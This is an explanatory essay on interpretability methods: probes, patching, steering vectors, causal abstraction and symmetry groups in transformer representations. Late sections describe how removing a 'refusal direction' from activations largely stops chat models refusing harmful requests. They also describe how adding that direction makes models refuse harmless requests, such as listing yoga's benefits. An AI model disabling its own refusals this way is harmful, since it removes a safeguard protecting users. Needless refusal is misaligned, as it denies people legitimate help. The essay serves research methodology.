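A good score doesn't even prove that the information is there in any interesting sense. Just as a linear probe on Othello-GPT's 512 entries can fit any labels on 513 positions, one on 4,096 entries can fit any two-way labelling of 4,097 texts. With twice as many texts, 8,194, it can still separate exactly half of all possible labellings, by a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. (Both results assume that the activations have no special alignment.)

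Researchers can detect this kind of fit by testing the probe on held-out data, meaning texts that weren't used in the fitting. A probe fitted to labels from coin tosses will be right on about half of these texts. But held-out texts are less help if they repeat something the probe can memorise. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to deal with this. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a 1 and "run" always a 0. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, but it may still score well on held-out data because the same words appear there. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that some popular probes had low selectivity.

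A third check compares the trained network with an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the people's emotions, because it tested so many regions that some passed by chance. The 2025 paper fits linear probes to BERT, an older language model, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the average activation over each text. It then repeats this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes on the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they could not be statistically distinguished from the probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed a trend towards the trained model doing better.

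Random networks can do this well because even an untrained BERT gives each word its own vector, so an average over the text keeps a rough record of which words it contains. A probe can then learn to count "awful" against a film and "wonderful" in its favour. The sentiment is present in the activations, but it was already present in the text, and the network has done little to extract it.

The right baseline depends on the question. For probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the paper keeps the trained starting vectors and randomises only the layers above them. The starting vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. This comparison measures what the layers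 add but not the full effect of training, because the starting vectors were trained too.

All three checks help to establish that information is present, but they don't test whether the model uses it. The probe for $g$ would pass all three.

### Replacing part of an activation

To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect on the output. Lee and colleagues propose a condition for a feature that a linear probe can read. The researcher specifies an intervention that gives the feature a different value, and the model causally uses the representation over the evaluation distribution if the intervention "produces the corresponding counterfactual change in the model's output behavior". Researchers ran this kind of test on Othello-GPT when they changed one tile in its internal representation and then checked the predicted moves.

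A common way to intervene is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, the base and the source, and records the source's activation at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the base again, replacing its activation at that layer and token with the source's. If the base is about a key and the source is about several keys, the model's verb should change from "is" to "are". But replacing the whole activation carries over everything that differs between the two texts, so a change in the output shows only that something at that layer and token mattered.

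Patching a subspace is more specific. It replaces only the part of the activation that lies along chosen directions:

$$a' = a_{\text{base}} + P\,(a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{base}})$$

Here $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, $Px = (x \cdot v)\,v$. Suppose the base sentence is about a man and has activation (−1, −0.5). If we patch along (1, 0) from a sentence about a woman, we get (1, −0.5) and the verb stays singular. If we patch along (0, 1) from a sentence about several men, we get (−1, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural. The model therefore uses number but not gender, although a probe reads both perfectly.

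The condition lets the researcher choose the intervention, and a poor choice can make an unused feature look used. For example, patching in the whole activation of a sentence about several women changes both $g$ and the verb. Changing only the direction that the probe reads would avoid this problem here, but the theorems about the last layer showed that the direction that measures a concept is often not the one that changes that concept alone.

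Deleting information can also give a different result from replacing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of a network with two internal values, $A$ and $B$, which both copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either value is 1. Setting $A$ to 0 never changes the output, because $B$ still has the correct value. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 does change it. So the network responds to $A$ even though it can work without it. Real networks have backup routes of this kind, so if deleting a direction doesn't reduce accuracy, that is weak evidence that the network wasn't using it.

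### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether decoding and steering succeed and fail together, as they would if a model always used the features that probes can read, and only those. It used function vectors, which are difference-in-means vectors for tasks. The function vector for naming capitals, for example, is the average activation at the end of prompts that include worked examples, minus the average for prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the task anyway.

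Nadaf used 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals, past tenses, translation into Spanish and spelling words backwards. The six models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each with and without training to follow instructions. To decode an answer, Nadaf used the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding vectors as if it came from the final layer. Nadaf counted decoding as successful if, at the best layer, the expected token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens more than 10 per cent of the time, and steering as successful if more than 10 per cent of the steered answers were right. The table shows how many of the 72 task-model pairs fell into each group.

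| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find it | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected most of the mismatches to be answers that the lens could find but steering couldn't produce. Only three were of this kind, all in Mistral, on tasks that involved reversing words or flipping the sentiment of a sentence. These three seem to contradict the paper's statement that steering matched or beat the lens for every task on every model. In the other ten, steering could produce answers that the lens couldn't find. The most striking case was naming capitals in the base version of Llama, where steering at layer 4 got 88 per cent right and the lens never found more than 5.6 per cent.

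This result is less surprising given that the lens read activations from runs without steering. Its best score for capitals came at layer 32, Llama's last layer, where the lens gives the model's ordinary prediction. The unsteered model therefore seldom ranked the expected token in its top ten. The steering vector presumably got the model to attempt a task it would not otherwise have attempted, with 28 layers left to compute the answer. The scoring also differed. A steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token.

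The two tests also involved different features. The same vector has to work for every country, so it can hardly contain a particular answer such as "Paris". When Nadaf applied the lens to the vectors, the top tokens were mostly nonsense, even for tasks where steering produced the right answer over 90 per cent of the time. The vector seems to encode the task, while the lens is used to detect the answer. Finding out whether decoding or steering can succeed here without the other would require a probe for the task.

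The logit lens is also a weak decoder, since nobody fits it to the feature in question. Nadaf therefore trained small non-linear networks to predict the answers, with networks trained on shuffled labels as a control. The networks trained on the real labels recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In three of the other five, the task was to name an object's typical colour. The decoder had the right colour in its top ten more than 80 per cent of the time, but so did the control, because there are so few common colours that a list of ten nearly always includes the right one. In those three cases, the test couldn't have detected the colour even if it was present in the activation.

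Nadaf also applied the lens to activations after steering. In the instruction-following version of Mistral, the share of object colours the lens recovered rose from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. In the base version of Llama, the lens recovered no more than 3.5 per cent of first letters at any layer, although steering produced the right letter more than a third of the time. A model can evidently respond to an added vector without any intermediate step that we can decode with the unembedding vectors.

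### Some concepts steer better than others

Nadaf's results vary widely by task and model around the averages. Across the six models, steering produced the correct past tense 82 to 98 per cent of the time, but the correct reversed word only 3 to 39 per cent of the time. It produced the correct category for a word (such as "animal" for "dog") 8.5 per cent of the time in the base version of Llama and 90.2 per cent in the base version of Gemma. These figures are for the best layer and steering strength, so they show what a vector can do after tuning.

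Steering worked best for tasks that a model could already do without it, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. A failure to steer may therefore reflect a lack of ability, and is by itself weak evidence about whether the model represents the concept linearly. It can also reflect the wording of the prompts. In the base version of Llama, a vector for antonyms was 74 per cent accurate both on the wording it came from and on new wordings, while accuracy for translation into Spanish fell from 83 to 66 per cent. The angle between two wordings' vectors barely helped to predict which would transfer, explaining at most an additional 1.1 per cent of the variance once the task was known.

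A steering vector that works on average can also have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. Nadaf cites Tan and colleagues, who found that steering often pushed a substantial share of inputs in the wrong direction. Nadaf found that steering almost never lowered a task's average accuracy, but both findings can hold because large gains on some inputs can outweigh losses on others. If the claim is that a model uses a direction for truth, the share of statements that the vector moves the wrong way is as relevant as the average effect.

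### Do steering vectors contain the matching features?

A vector that steers well may not encode the concept it is named after. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests this by using a sparse autoencoder to split steering vectors into its learned features. If a vector encodes its concept, the concept's own feature should rank near the top. Shukla tried 950 concepts, four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. In each of the 20 combinations of method and layer, the matching feature appeared in the top 20 for at most 0.4 per cent of concepts, or about four in 950. No combination did significantly better than chance after correction for the number of tests.

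The vectors still changed the model's behaviour, and those found by gradient descent had the largest effects even though they were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. This fits the worry, raised by Hewitt's steering experiments, that an optimised vector may change behaviour without following any direction the model uses for the concept. Vectors computed directly from activations overlapped more with the autoencoder's features, but mainly with those for formatting and syntax.

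The result could equally be a failure of the autoencoder. It may have no feature for the concept, or may have split the concept among dozens of narrower features, or someone may have mislabelled the right feature. A steering vector is also an unusual input, because autoencoders learn from activations, whereas a steering vector is often a difference between activations and can contain features with negative strengths. For example, a vector for "happy" minus "sad" contains the "sad" feature at strength −1, which the usual encoder sets to zero. The encoder also removes small readings, so a short vector may activate no features.

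Other work supports some of these suspicions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that each type of autoencoder has a built-in assumption about geometry. The usual type relies on a flat boundary to separate a concept from the rest, and another common type relies on angles. For *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), researchers trained autoencoders on steering vectors instead of activations. When difference-in-means vectors were rescaled to the length of the training vectors, these autoencoders could rebuild them with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. So an autoencoder can handle such vectors if it was trained on similar ones. But each reconstruction used 9 to 14 of the 16 features, which is hardly sparse, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that any one feature matches the concept.

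Testing vectors whose content is known could separate the two explanations. If the steering vector comes from the autoencoder's own list, the test should recover the right feature nearly every time. If it doesn't, the test is at fault. If it does, and the feature for a concept is also active on texts about that concept, then the feature's absence from a steering vector is evidence against the vector. On the evidence so far, Shukla's result shows that steering vectors and autoencoder features for the same concepts don't match, but not which is wrong.

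### When any network matches any algorithm

The interventions described so far all work along straight directions, so they would miss a feature that a network stores in some other way, as the small recurrent networks with onion representations do. Curved maps could find such features, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that if we allow any map at all, causal claims carry almost no information.

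Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for an invertible map $\varphi$ that turns the network's activations into new lists of numbers in which each variable has its own entries. To test the map, the researcher applies $\varphi$ to the activations from a base input and a source input, copies one variable's entries from source to base, applies the inverse of $\varphi$, and lets the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change. If $\varphi$ is a rotation, this procedure is subspace patching.

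One of the tasks uses texts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm records in a single variable whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. Changing the variable from "second" to "first" should change the answer to "Kristi".

A suitable $\varphi$ always exists because we can construct one. It maps each text's activation to a pair containing the variable's value and a serial number for the text. If this text is number 7, its pair is (second, 7). Copying the value from a source where the giver comes first yields (first, 7). No real text has that pair, so we can have the inverse map assign it an activation that makes the network output "Kristi". If the source has the same value as the base, the pair and the activation don't change, and the output is right as long as the network can do the task.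 The match is perfect because we filled in $\varphi$ as a lookup table to make it so.

Their theorem makes the argument precise for any algorithm. It assumes that different inputs produce different activations, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output, that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the network solves the task and has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. With a linear map, we can't choose a convenient result for each new pair, because what the map does to 4,096 independent activations determines what it does to every other activation.

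Perfect maps might still be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried training them. Flexible eight-layer maps scored nearly perfectly on Pythia language models of several sizes, including two that never learn the task. They also reached 100 per cent on models with random weights, which goes beyond the theorem because those models can't do the task either. The trained map was presumably solving the task itself, by detecting the pattern of names and producing an activation that happened to lead to the right one. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on a fully trained model, and their scores rose over the model's training roughly as its own accuracy did.

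The choice of map can also reverse a finding about where a model uses a variable. In another task, a small network was given two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs were matching or both were non-matching, as opposed to one of each. With linear maps, the variable "the first two are the same" was easy to find in the first two layers and much harder to find in the third. With non-linear maps, it could be found almost perfectly in all three. Whether layer 3 uses the variable therefore depends on which maps are allowed.

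Some limit on the maps is therefore part of what a causal claim means. "The network uses this variable" means that some map of an allowed kind isolates the variable, and that interventions through that map have the right effects. If every map is allowed, the claim is true of practically every variable. Allowing only linear maps makes it possible for the claim to be false, but a study will then miss variables that the network stores in other ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its score. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier. They tried control tasks and measures of how complex a probe must be to reach a given accuracy, but never settled the argument.

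### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is that a lookup table should fail on anything it hasn't seen. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in their own experiments. The flexible maps worked on new texts with familiar names but failed on names absent from training. A map that had found the network's own variable for "first" or "second" shouldn't depend on which names appear.

Thomas Icard and co-authors develop this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept the theorem and even the permissive definition, on which almost every network implements almost every algorithm. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had made similar arguments about physical objects and computer programs decades earlier. Icard and his co-authors think the theorem shows only that implementing an algorithm is not enough to explain behaviour. We almost always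 want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do next, and a map that works only on a fixed list of inputs and outputs doesn't do that.

One example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether the pairs match, that is, whether both are "same" or both are "different". If the child judges each pair and compares the judgements, the same method should work with arrows in place of faces. If it doesn't, we would conclude that the child had no general representation of sameness. Researchers have made similar predictions about language models. In one task, a model checks whether a price lies between two numbers, and the price may be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Variables found with linear maps helped predict which versions of the task the model would get right.

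*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also sets a higher standard for the word "represent". Part of a system represents a property if the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can be wrong. For example, a network misrepresents two different faces if it responds to them as if they were the same and then gives the wrong answer. A lookup table that we adjust to fit every output, including the mistakes, cannot be wrong in this way.

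This reply restricts how the map must perform instead of what form it can take. Linearity is then a reasonable first guess, because later layers can easily read linear representations. Icard and co-authors say they know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation, though they count multidimensional features, such as the circle that represents the days of the week, as linear.

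### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem entirely. In the two-entry model, gender has no effect on the verb. Suppose we patch along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$, with a man, (−1, −0.5), as the base and a woman, (1, −0.5), as the source. They differ by (2, 0), whose projection onto $v$ is (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural. If we swap the base and source, we get (0, −1.5) and the verb stays singular. The experiment seems to show that the model chooses singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women, but the verb changes only because patching along $v$ turns a difference in the gender entry into a change in both entries, including the one that determines the verb.

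In *Parasite Features*, from which this example is adapted, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in real models. They got the nonsensical rule about gender and verbs to work in Pythia-1B. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. Other researchers had proposed this variable as a plausible part of how the model adds. Patching its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They couldn't isolate such a variable with rotations alone, but they could with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions.

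Deleting those two dimensions, however, lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs made no difference on average. Models can compensate for deletions, so this result isn't conclusive. More tellingly, the same method could make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no method of addition would require.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had described a similar illusion in 2023, in which patching combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that patching along a direction that later layers partly ignore is not wrong in itself, since a network may store a feature at an angle to the directions from which it later reads it. The objection in *Parasite Features* is instead that the two directions are unrelated in the model's normal operation. That is clear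 for gender and English verbs, but it is disputed for a proposed step in arithmetic.

Sutter and colleagues moved activations around a plane and recorded which verb the model preferred at each point. For real agreement between subject and verb, activations from unaltered singular sentences lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and those from plural sentences lay in the region that produces plural verbs. For the false rule about gender, activations from sentences about men and about women were far apart in the plane, but both groups lay where the model's output doesn't change. Making the verb plural required moving activations at right angles to the line between the two groups, and changing gender alone never moves them in that direction.

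## When two representations count as the same

Whether a network uses a variable depends on which maps researchers may apply to its activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that even claims involving no intervention depend on a similar choice about which changes of coordinates leave a representation the same. If rotating all the activations leaves it the same, a claim about one entry of the vector isn't a claim about the representation. If stretching them along one direction also leaves it the same, neither is a claim about an angle. Researchers seldom specify which changes they allow. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

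In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Felix Klein organised geometry by sorting properties according to the transformations that preserve them. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) had already proposed defining interpretability itself in a similar way.

### Three groups of transformations

A group is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of doing any two members in a row. The rotations of a plane about a fixed point form a group. These conditions let "the same" keep its ordinary meaning. If a transformation in the group turns representation A into B, its inverse turns B into A. If another turns B into C, doing both in a row turns A into C, so A and C count as the same too.

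Yao and colleagues consider transformations that replace every activation $h$ with $Ah + t$, where the matrix $A$ and the shift $t$ are the same for all inputs. Three groups of these transformations differ in which matrices can serve as $A$.

| Group | What $A$ may do | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | Anything that can be undone, including uneven stretches | Straight lines, equal steps, the number of dimensions a set of activations spans |
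| Similarity | Rotate, reflect, and scale all directions equally | Also angles between steps, and which activations are nearest neighbours |
| Isometry | Rotate and reflect | Also lengths and distances |

If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", the two steps stay equal after any affine change, because subtracting cancels $t$. The claim of a shared step therefore doesn't depend on lengths or angles, but the usual evidence for it does. Vectors from real models are only roughly parallel, and an uneven stretch can make them much less so. Yao and colleagues make the same point about the hypothesis in general. None of its common versions mentions angles, but researchers support them with cosines, which require restricting the allowed changes to the similarity group or a smaller one, or with an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which requires restricting them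 to the isometry group.

The group of changes that a comparison ignores can also be too large. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) repeats a criticism of comparisons that ignore all invertible linear changes. With 1,000 texts and activations of 4,096 entries, such a change can turn one network's activations into those of nearly any other network of the same width, so a match would not be evidence that the two networks represent the texts similarly.

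*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) had already compared networks by choosing a group of transformations and treating two representations as equal if a transformation in the group maps one to the other. There, the group is a parameter of the metric and must be chosen so that the resulting distances form a valid metric, whereas Yao and colleagues treat the group as part of the hypothesis.

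### A probe and a steering vector under a stretch

Suppose that an activation is (3, 4), a steering vector is (1, 1), and a probe has the weights (1, 1). The probe reads 7, and after we add the steering vector it reads 9. Now stretch the first axis tenfold. The activation becomes (30, 4), and the steering vector, being a difference between activations, becomes (10, 1). To go on reading 7, the probe has to shrink its first weight to 0.1:

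$$(0.1,\, 1) \cdot (30,\, 4) = 7, \qquad (0.1,\, 1) \cdot (40,\, 5) = 9$$

No reading has changed, before or after steering. But the cosine between the probe and the steering vector was 1 and is now

$$\frac{(0.1,\,1)\cdot(10,\,1)}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{2}{10.1} \approx 0.2$$

In general, a change of coordinates $A$ turns a steering vector $v$ into $Av$ and a probe $w$ into $A^{-\top}w$. Software stores both as lists of $d$ numbers, so it is easy to use one as the other. Adding the probe's weights to the activation raises the probe's reading by 2 in the original coordinates but by only 1.01 in the stretched ones, so "steer with the probe" is a different intervention in each.

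Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under every invertible linear change, except the useless rule that always returns zero. In two dimensions, for example, the probe (1, 0) reads the first entry of each activation. This probe stays the same if we double the second entry of every activation, or if we add the first entry to the second. A consistent rule would therefore have to return a steering vector that also stays the same under both changes. But doubling the second entry alters every vector except those of the form $(x, 0)$, and adding the first entry to the second turns $(x, 0)$ into $(x, x)$, so only the zero vector is left.

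The proof covers rules that use only the probe. A rule that may also use the activations can multiply the probe by their covariance matrix. Suppose this matrix is the identity before the stretch. Afterwards, it is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so multiplying by it converts (0.1, 1) into (10, 1), as it should. The causal inner product works for a similar reason, since Park, Choe and Veitch compute it from the model's unembedding vectors.

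Using a fixed inner product instead, such as the ordinary dot product, limits what one can claim. Under a rotation, a probe and a steering vector turn together. Doubling every activation doubles the steering vector and halves the probe, which preserves the angle between them but changes their relative lengths. The cosine between them is therefore meaningful under the similarity group, but adding the probe's weights as a steering vector makes sense only under isometries. Yao and colleagues note that Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making models more truthful, avoids the length problem. It rescales a probe's direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, so the steering vector scales with the activations.

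### Where a transformer allows the stretch

So far the stretch has changed only how we describe activations, but in some parts of a transformer we can build it into the weights without changing what the model does.

An attention head decides how much information to copy from each earlier token. It multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a query for the current token, and by another to get a key for each token it might copy from. The score of each pair is the dot product of query and key. For the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4), the score is 11. If we edit the two matrices so that the first entry of every query is ten times larger and the first entry of every key ten times smaller, the score is still

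$$(10,\, 2) \cdot (0.3,\, 4) = 11$$

As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states, we can apply any invertible change to the queries and undo it on the keys without changing any score or later output.

Many current models restrict this freedom with rotary position embeddings, which split the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. Yao and colleagues find that when all pairs rotate at different speeds, one can still turn each pair by any angle and scale it by any factor, independently of the others. One can no longer stretch a single entry, but one can stretch a pair tenfold, which is enough to change the angles between vectors. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a related freedom that position embeddings don't affect. In the part of the head that copies, one can enlarge the copied values and shrink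 the matrix that writes them to the residual stream.

Fewer transformations can be undone in the residual stream, because the model rescales each activation according to its overall size before each layer. Take the activation (3, 4), which has length 5. The stretch multiplies the first coordinate by 10, giving (30, 4), which has length 30.3. Dividing by that length and then undoing the stretch gives a vector only about a sixth as long as it should be. The activation (0, 1) is unaffected. Since the error varies between activations, no fixed change to the next layer's weights can correct it.

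Rotations don't change lengths, and *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to rotate the residual stream without affecting the output. But as Sweeney (2026) explains in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, the usual rescaling step also multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain, and a rotation mixes entries with different gains. One therefore has to fold the gains into the neighbouring matrices before rotating. Otherwise, one can generally only reorder the entries and flip their signs. Sweeney applied random changes of the permitted kinds to seven models, and the output scores changed by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs in GPT-2, whose version of the rescaling step doesn't allow this, changed them by 105.8.

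Yao and colleagues derive from such facts the rule that a claim about some point in a model must remain true under any change of coordinates that the architecture allows there without changing the model's function. The claim "entry 17 of the residual stream responds to French" breaks this rule because an equivalent model could have that information in entry 203 with the opposite sign. The allowed changes preserve the angle between two residual-stream directions, but not the angle between two keys.

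### Cosines between attention keys

Language models store the keys of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and for long texts this store takes up a lot of memory. *KeyDiff* (Park, Jones et al., 2025) reduces it by discarding the keys with the highest average cosine similarity to the rest. When the store was limited to about 8,000 tokens, two Llama models lost at most 0.04 per cent of their accuracy on a set of long-text tasks. The proposed explanation is that keys pointing in unusual directions tend to receive more attention, whatever the query.

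Yao and colleagues accept that the method performs well, but not that the explanation describes the model. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose the store has room for only one of three keys, so the method keeps the one with the lowest total cosine. The right-hand columns show the same keys with their first entries divided by ten.

| Key | Total cosine with the other two | Rescaled key | Total cosine with the other two |
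|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.89 | (0.1, 0) | 0.20 |
| (2, 1) | 1.34 | (0.2, 1) | 1.18 |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | (0, 1) | 0.98 |

The method keeps the third key in the first case and the first key in the second. With the queries adjusted to match, every attention score is the same in both, so the two models compute the same function until the method starts discarding keys. (With rotary embeddings, the example still works if each number stands for a pair of entries.)

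A replacement that Yao and colleagues suggest measures the difference between two keys by how much it would matter to swap them:

$$d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(q \cdot k_1 - q \cdot k_2)^2\big]$$

The average runs over the queries $q$ that the model produces. This measure depends only on attention scores, so it is the same in all equivalent models. If the queries spread equally in all directions and the keys have equal lengths, it ranks pairs of keys just as cosine similarity does. The original rule may therefore work because trained models come close enough to that case, which one could check. A practical drawback of the replacement is that it needs statistics about queries, while KeyDiff was attractive partly because it needs none. Yao and colleagues don't test the replacement as a way to save memory.

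### Four things to state

Yao and colleagues ask researchers to specify a group, an object, a procedure that produces the object, and an assertion about it, as well as the place in the network where they read the activations. A recent claim about refusal shows what this involves. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, report that different kinds of refusal have geometrically distinct directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT. They looked at 11 categories, such as refusing to help with crimes, refusing questions too incomplete to answer, and refusing harmless requests by mistake. Written out in full, the claim could be:

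- **Place:** the residual stream at layer 20, just before the model's reply begins.
- **Group:** similarities.
- **Object:** 11 directions, without their lengths.
- **Procedure:** for each category, a difference-in-means vector from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.
- **Assertion:** the cosine between two of the directions is typically between 0.4 and 0.6.

The specification must pass two checks. When we change coordinates by a member of the group, the procedure must give the same object, expressed in the new coordinates, and the assertion must keep its truth value. Differences between averages pass the first check under any affine change, and cosines pass the second under similarities. The group also includes the rotations that the residual stream allows, which is the minimum the architecture requires.

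It would fail if representations related by any invertible affine map counted as the same. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, and stretching the space tenfold along the line midway between them raises the cosine to 0.99. The only conclusion left would be that the directions aren't identical, which is almost bound to be true of averages over 32 prompts.

The procedure needs its own entry because two procedures can produce the same type of object but make different assumptions. If Joad and colleagues had taken the direction along which activations vary most, they would have needed the similarity group before comparing anything, since a stretch can change which direction has the most variation. The common practice of penalising large probe weights assumes even more. If the first component of the activations is stretched tenfold, it needs only a tenth of its former weight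 to have the same effect. The penalty for using it is then smaller, so a newly fitted probe will rely on it more.

### One refusal vector, used in two ways

Yao and colleagues' main example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors for harmful versus harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept the most effective one, $r$. Adding $r$ to the activations at its original layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

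For the opposite test, they scaled $r$ to length 1, which gives $\hat r$, and removed whatever part of each activation lay along it, at every layer and token:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

The models then largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

Yao and colleagues object that the two tests concern different objects. The first adds a displacement, which doubles when $r$ is doubled and reverses when $r$ is reversed. The second uses only the line through $r$, so doubling or reversing $r$ doesn't affect it. They think the combined conclusion is stronger than either test establishes.

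The tests also depend on different properties of the space. Let $r$ be (1, 1) and the activation (3, 1). Adding $r$ gives (4, 2), and deleting the direction gives (1, −1). After the tenfold stretch, $r$ is (10, 1) and the activation is (30, 1). Adding gives (40, 2), which is the same point as before in the new coordinates. Deleting gives about (0.2, −1.98), which is (0.02, −1.98) in the old coordinates rather than (1, −1). So deletion, unlike addition, depends on which directions count as perpendicular. Addition also needs no outside standard of length, because $r$ gets its length from the activations.

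Researchers may rescale a vector to a standard length and then choose a number to multiply it by. Joad and colleagues used vectors of length 1 and multiplied them by 100 in Gemma-2-9B-IT but by 2.5 in Llama-3-8B. Gemma's activations may be larger than Llama's, so these numbers don't show that Gemma needed a push forty times as strong.

Deletion also assumes a meaningful zero. Suppose readings along $\hat r$ average 3 for harmless prompts and 5 for harmful ones. Subtracting $r$ would lower a typical harmful prompt's reading to 3, the harmless average, but deletion sets every prompt's reading to 0, where neither kind is found. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees a sensible result at 0, and reports that deletion made some models produce nonsense.

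The complaint about two objects is weaker than the one about assumptions. Yao and colleagues allow comparisons between different types of object if there is an explicit conversion that respects the group, and taking the line that a displacement determines is such a conversion. Arditi and colleagues can therefore say that both tests involve the same line. But a line doesn't determine a displacement, so successfully deleting a line doesn't show how far to push along it, or even in which direction.

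Together, the two tests show that each of the 13 models has a line along which one push triggers refusal and whose removal prevents most refusals, on the kinds of prompt tested. They don't show that this is the only line that works, that every kind of refusal depends on it, or that it represents refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling their paper "more of an existence proof" and saying that the direction might represent harm or danger instead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses refusal as its worked example and likewise says that such experiments show that intervening on the direction changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that anyone has found the refusal mechanism.

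The later experiments by Joad and colleagues show that the number of directions counted can depend on whether they are added or deleted. When the researchers added their 11 directions one at a time, all had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, though the style of the refusals differed. By that test, the 11 could be counted as one. But after the direction for safety refusals was deleted, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities, so those refusals evidently depend on something else as well.

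Two steering vectors could also count as the same if they change the output in the same way. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that many different vectors are the same under this definition, because adding any component that later layers ignore doesn't change the output. The paper also compares difference-in-means vectors with directions of greatest variation for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the outputs differed little.

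That comparison mixes different types of object. A direction of greatest variation is a line with no preferred end, so a cosine of −0.54 could equally have been 0.54. Adding the direction to an activation requires choosing which way it points, and two vectors that partly oppose each other should not have the same effect on sentiment when added, unless both effects are small.

### Objections and replies

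Yao and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that a researcher can make any claim pass by declaring a small enough group of transformations. If the group contains only "do nothing", even the sign of entry 17 counts as a fact about the representation. They reply that a claim is stronger the larger the group under which it holds, and that the architecture sets the smallest group a researcher may declare.

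The minimum is enough to settle the question for queries and keys, but it leaves much open in the residual stream, where most work on linear representation takes place. Appealing to the largest group helps only in judging a single assertion. "These two directions aren't identical" stays true under more changes than "their cosine is 0.5", but it is less informative. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* suggests a more practical approach, which is to choose according to the intended use. For example, two classes can be separated with a linear boundary in any affine coordinates, but editing individual facts requires knowing the individual components.

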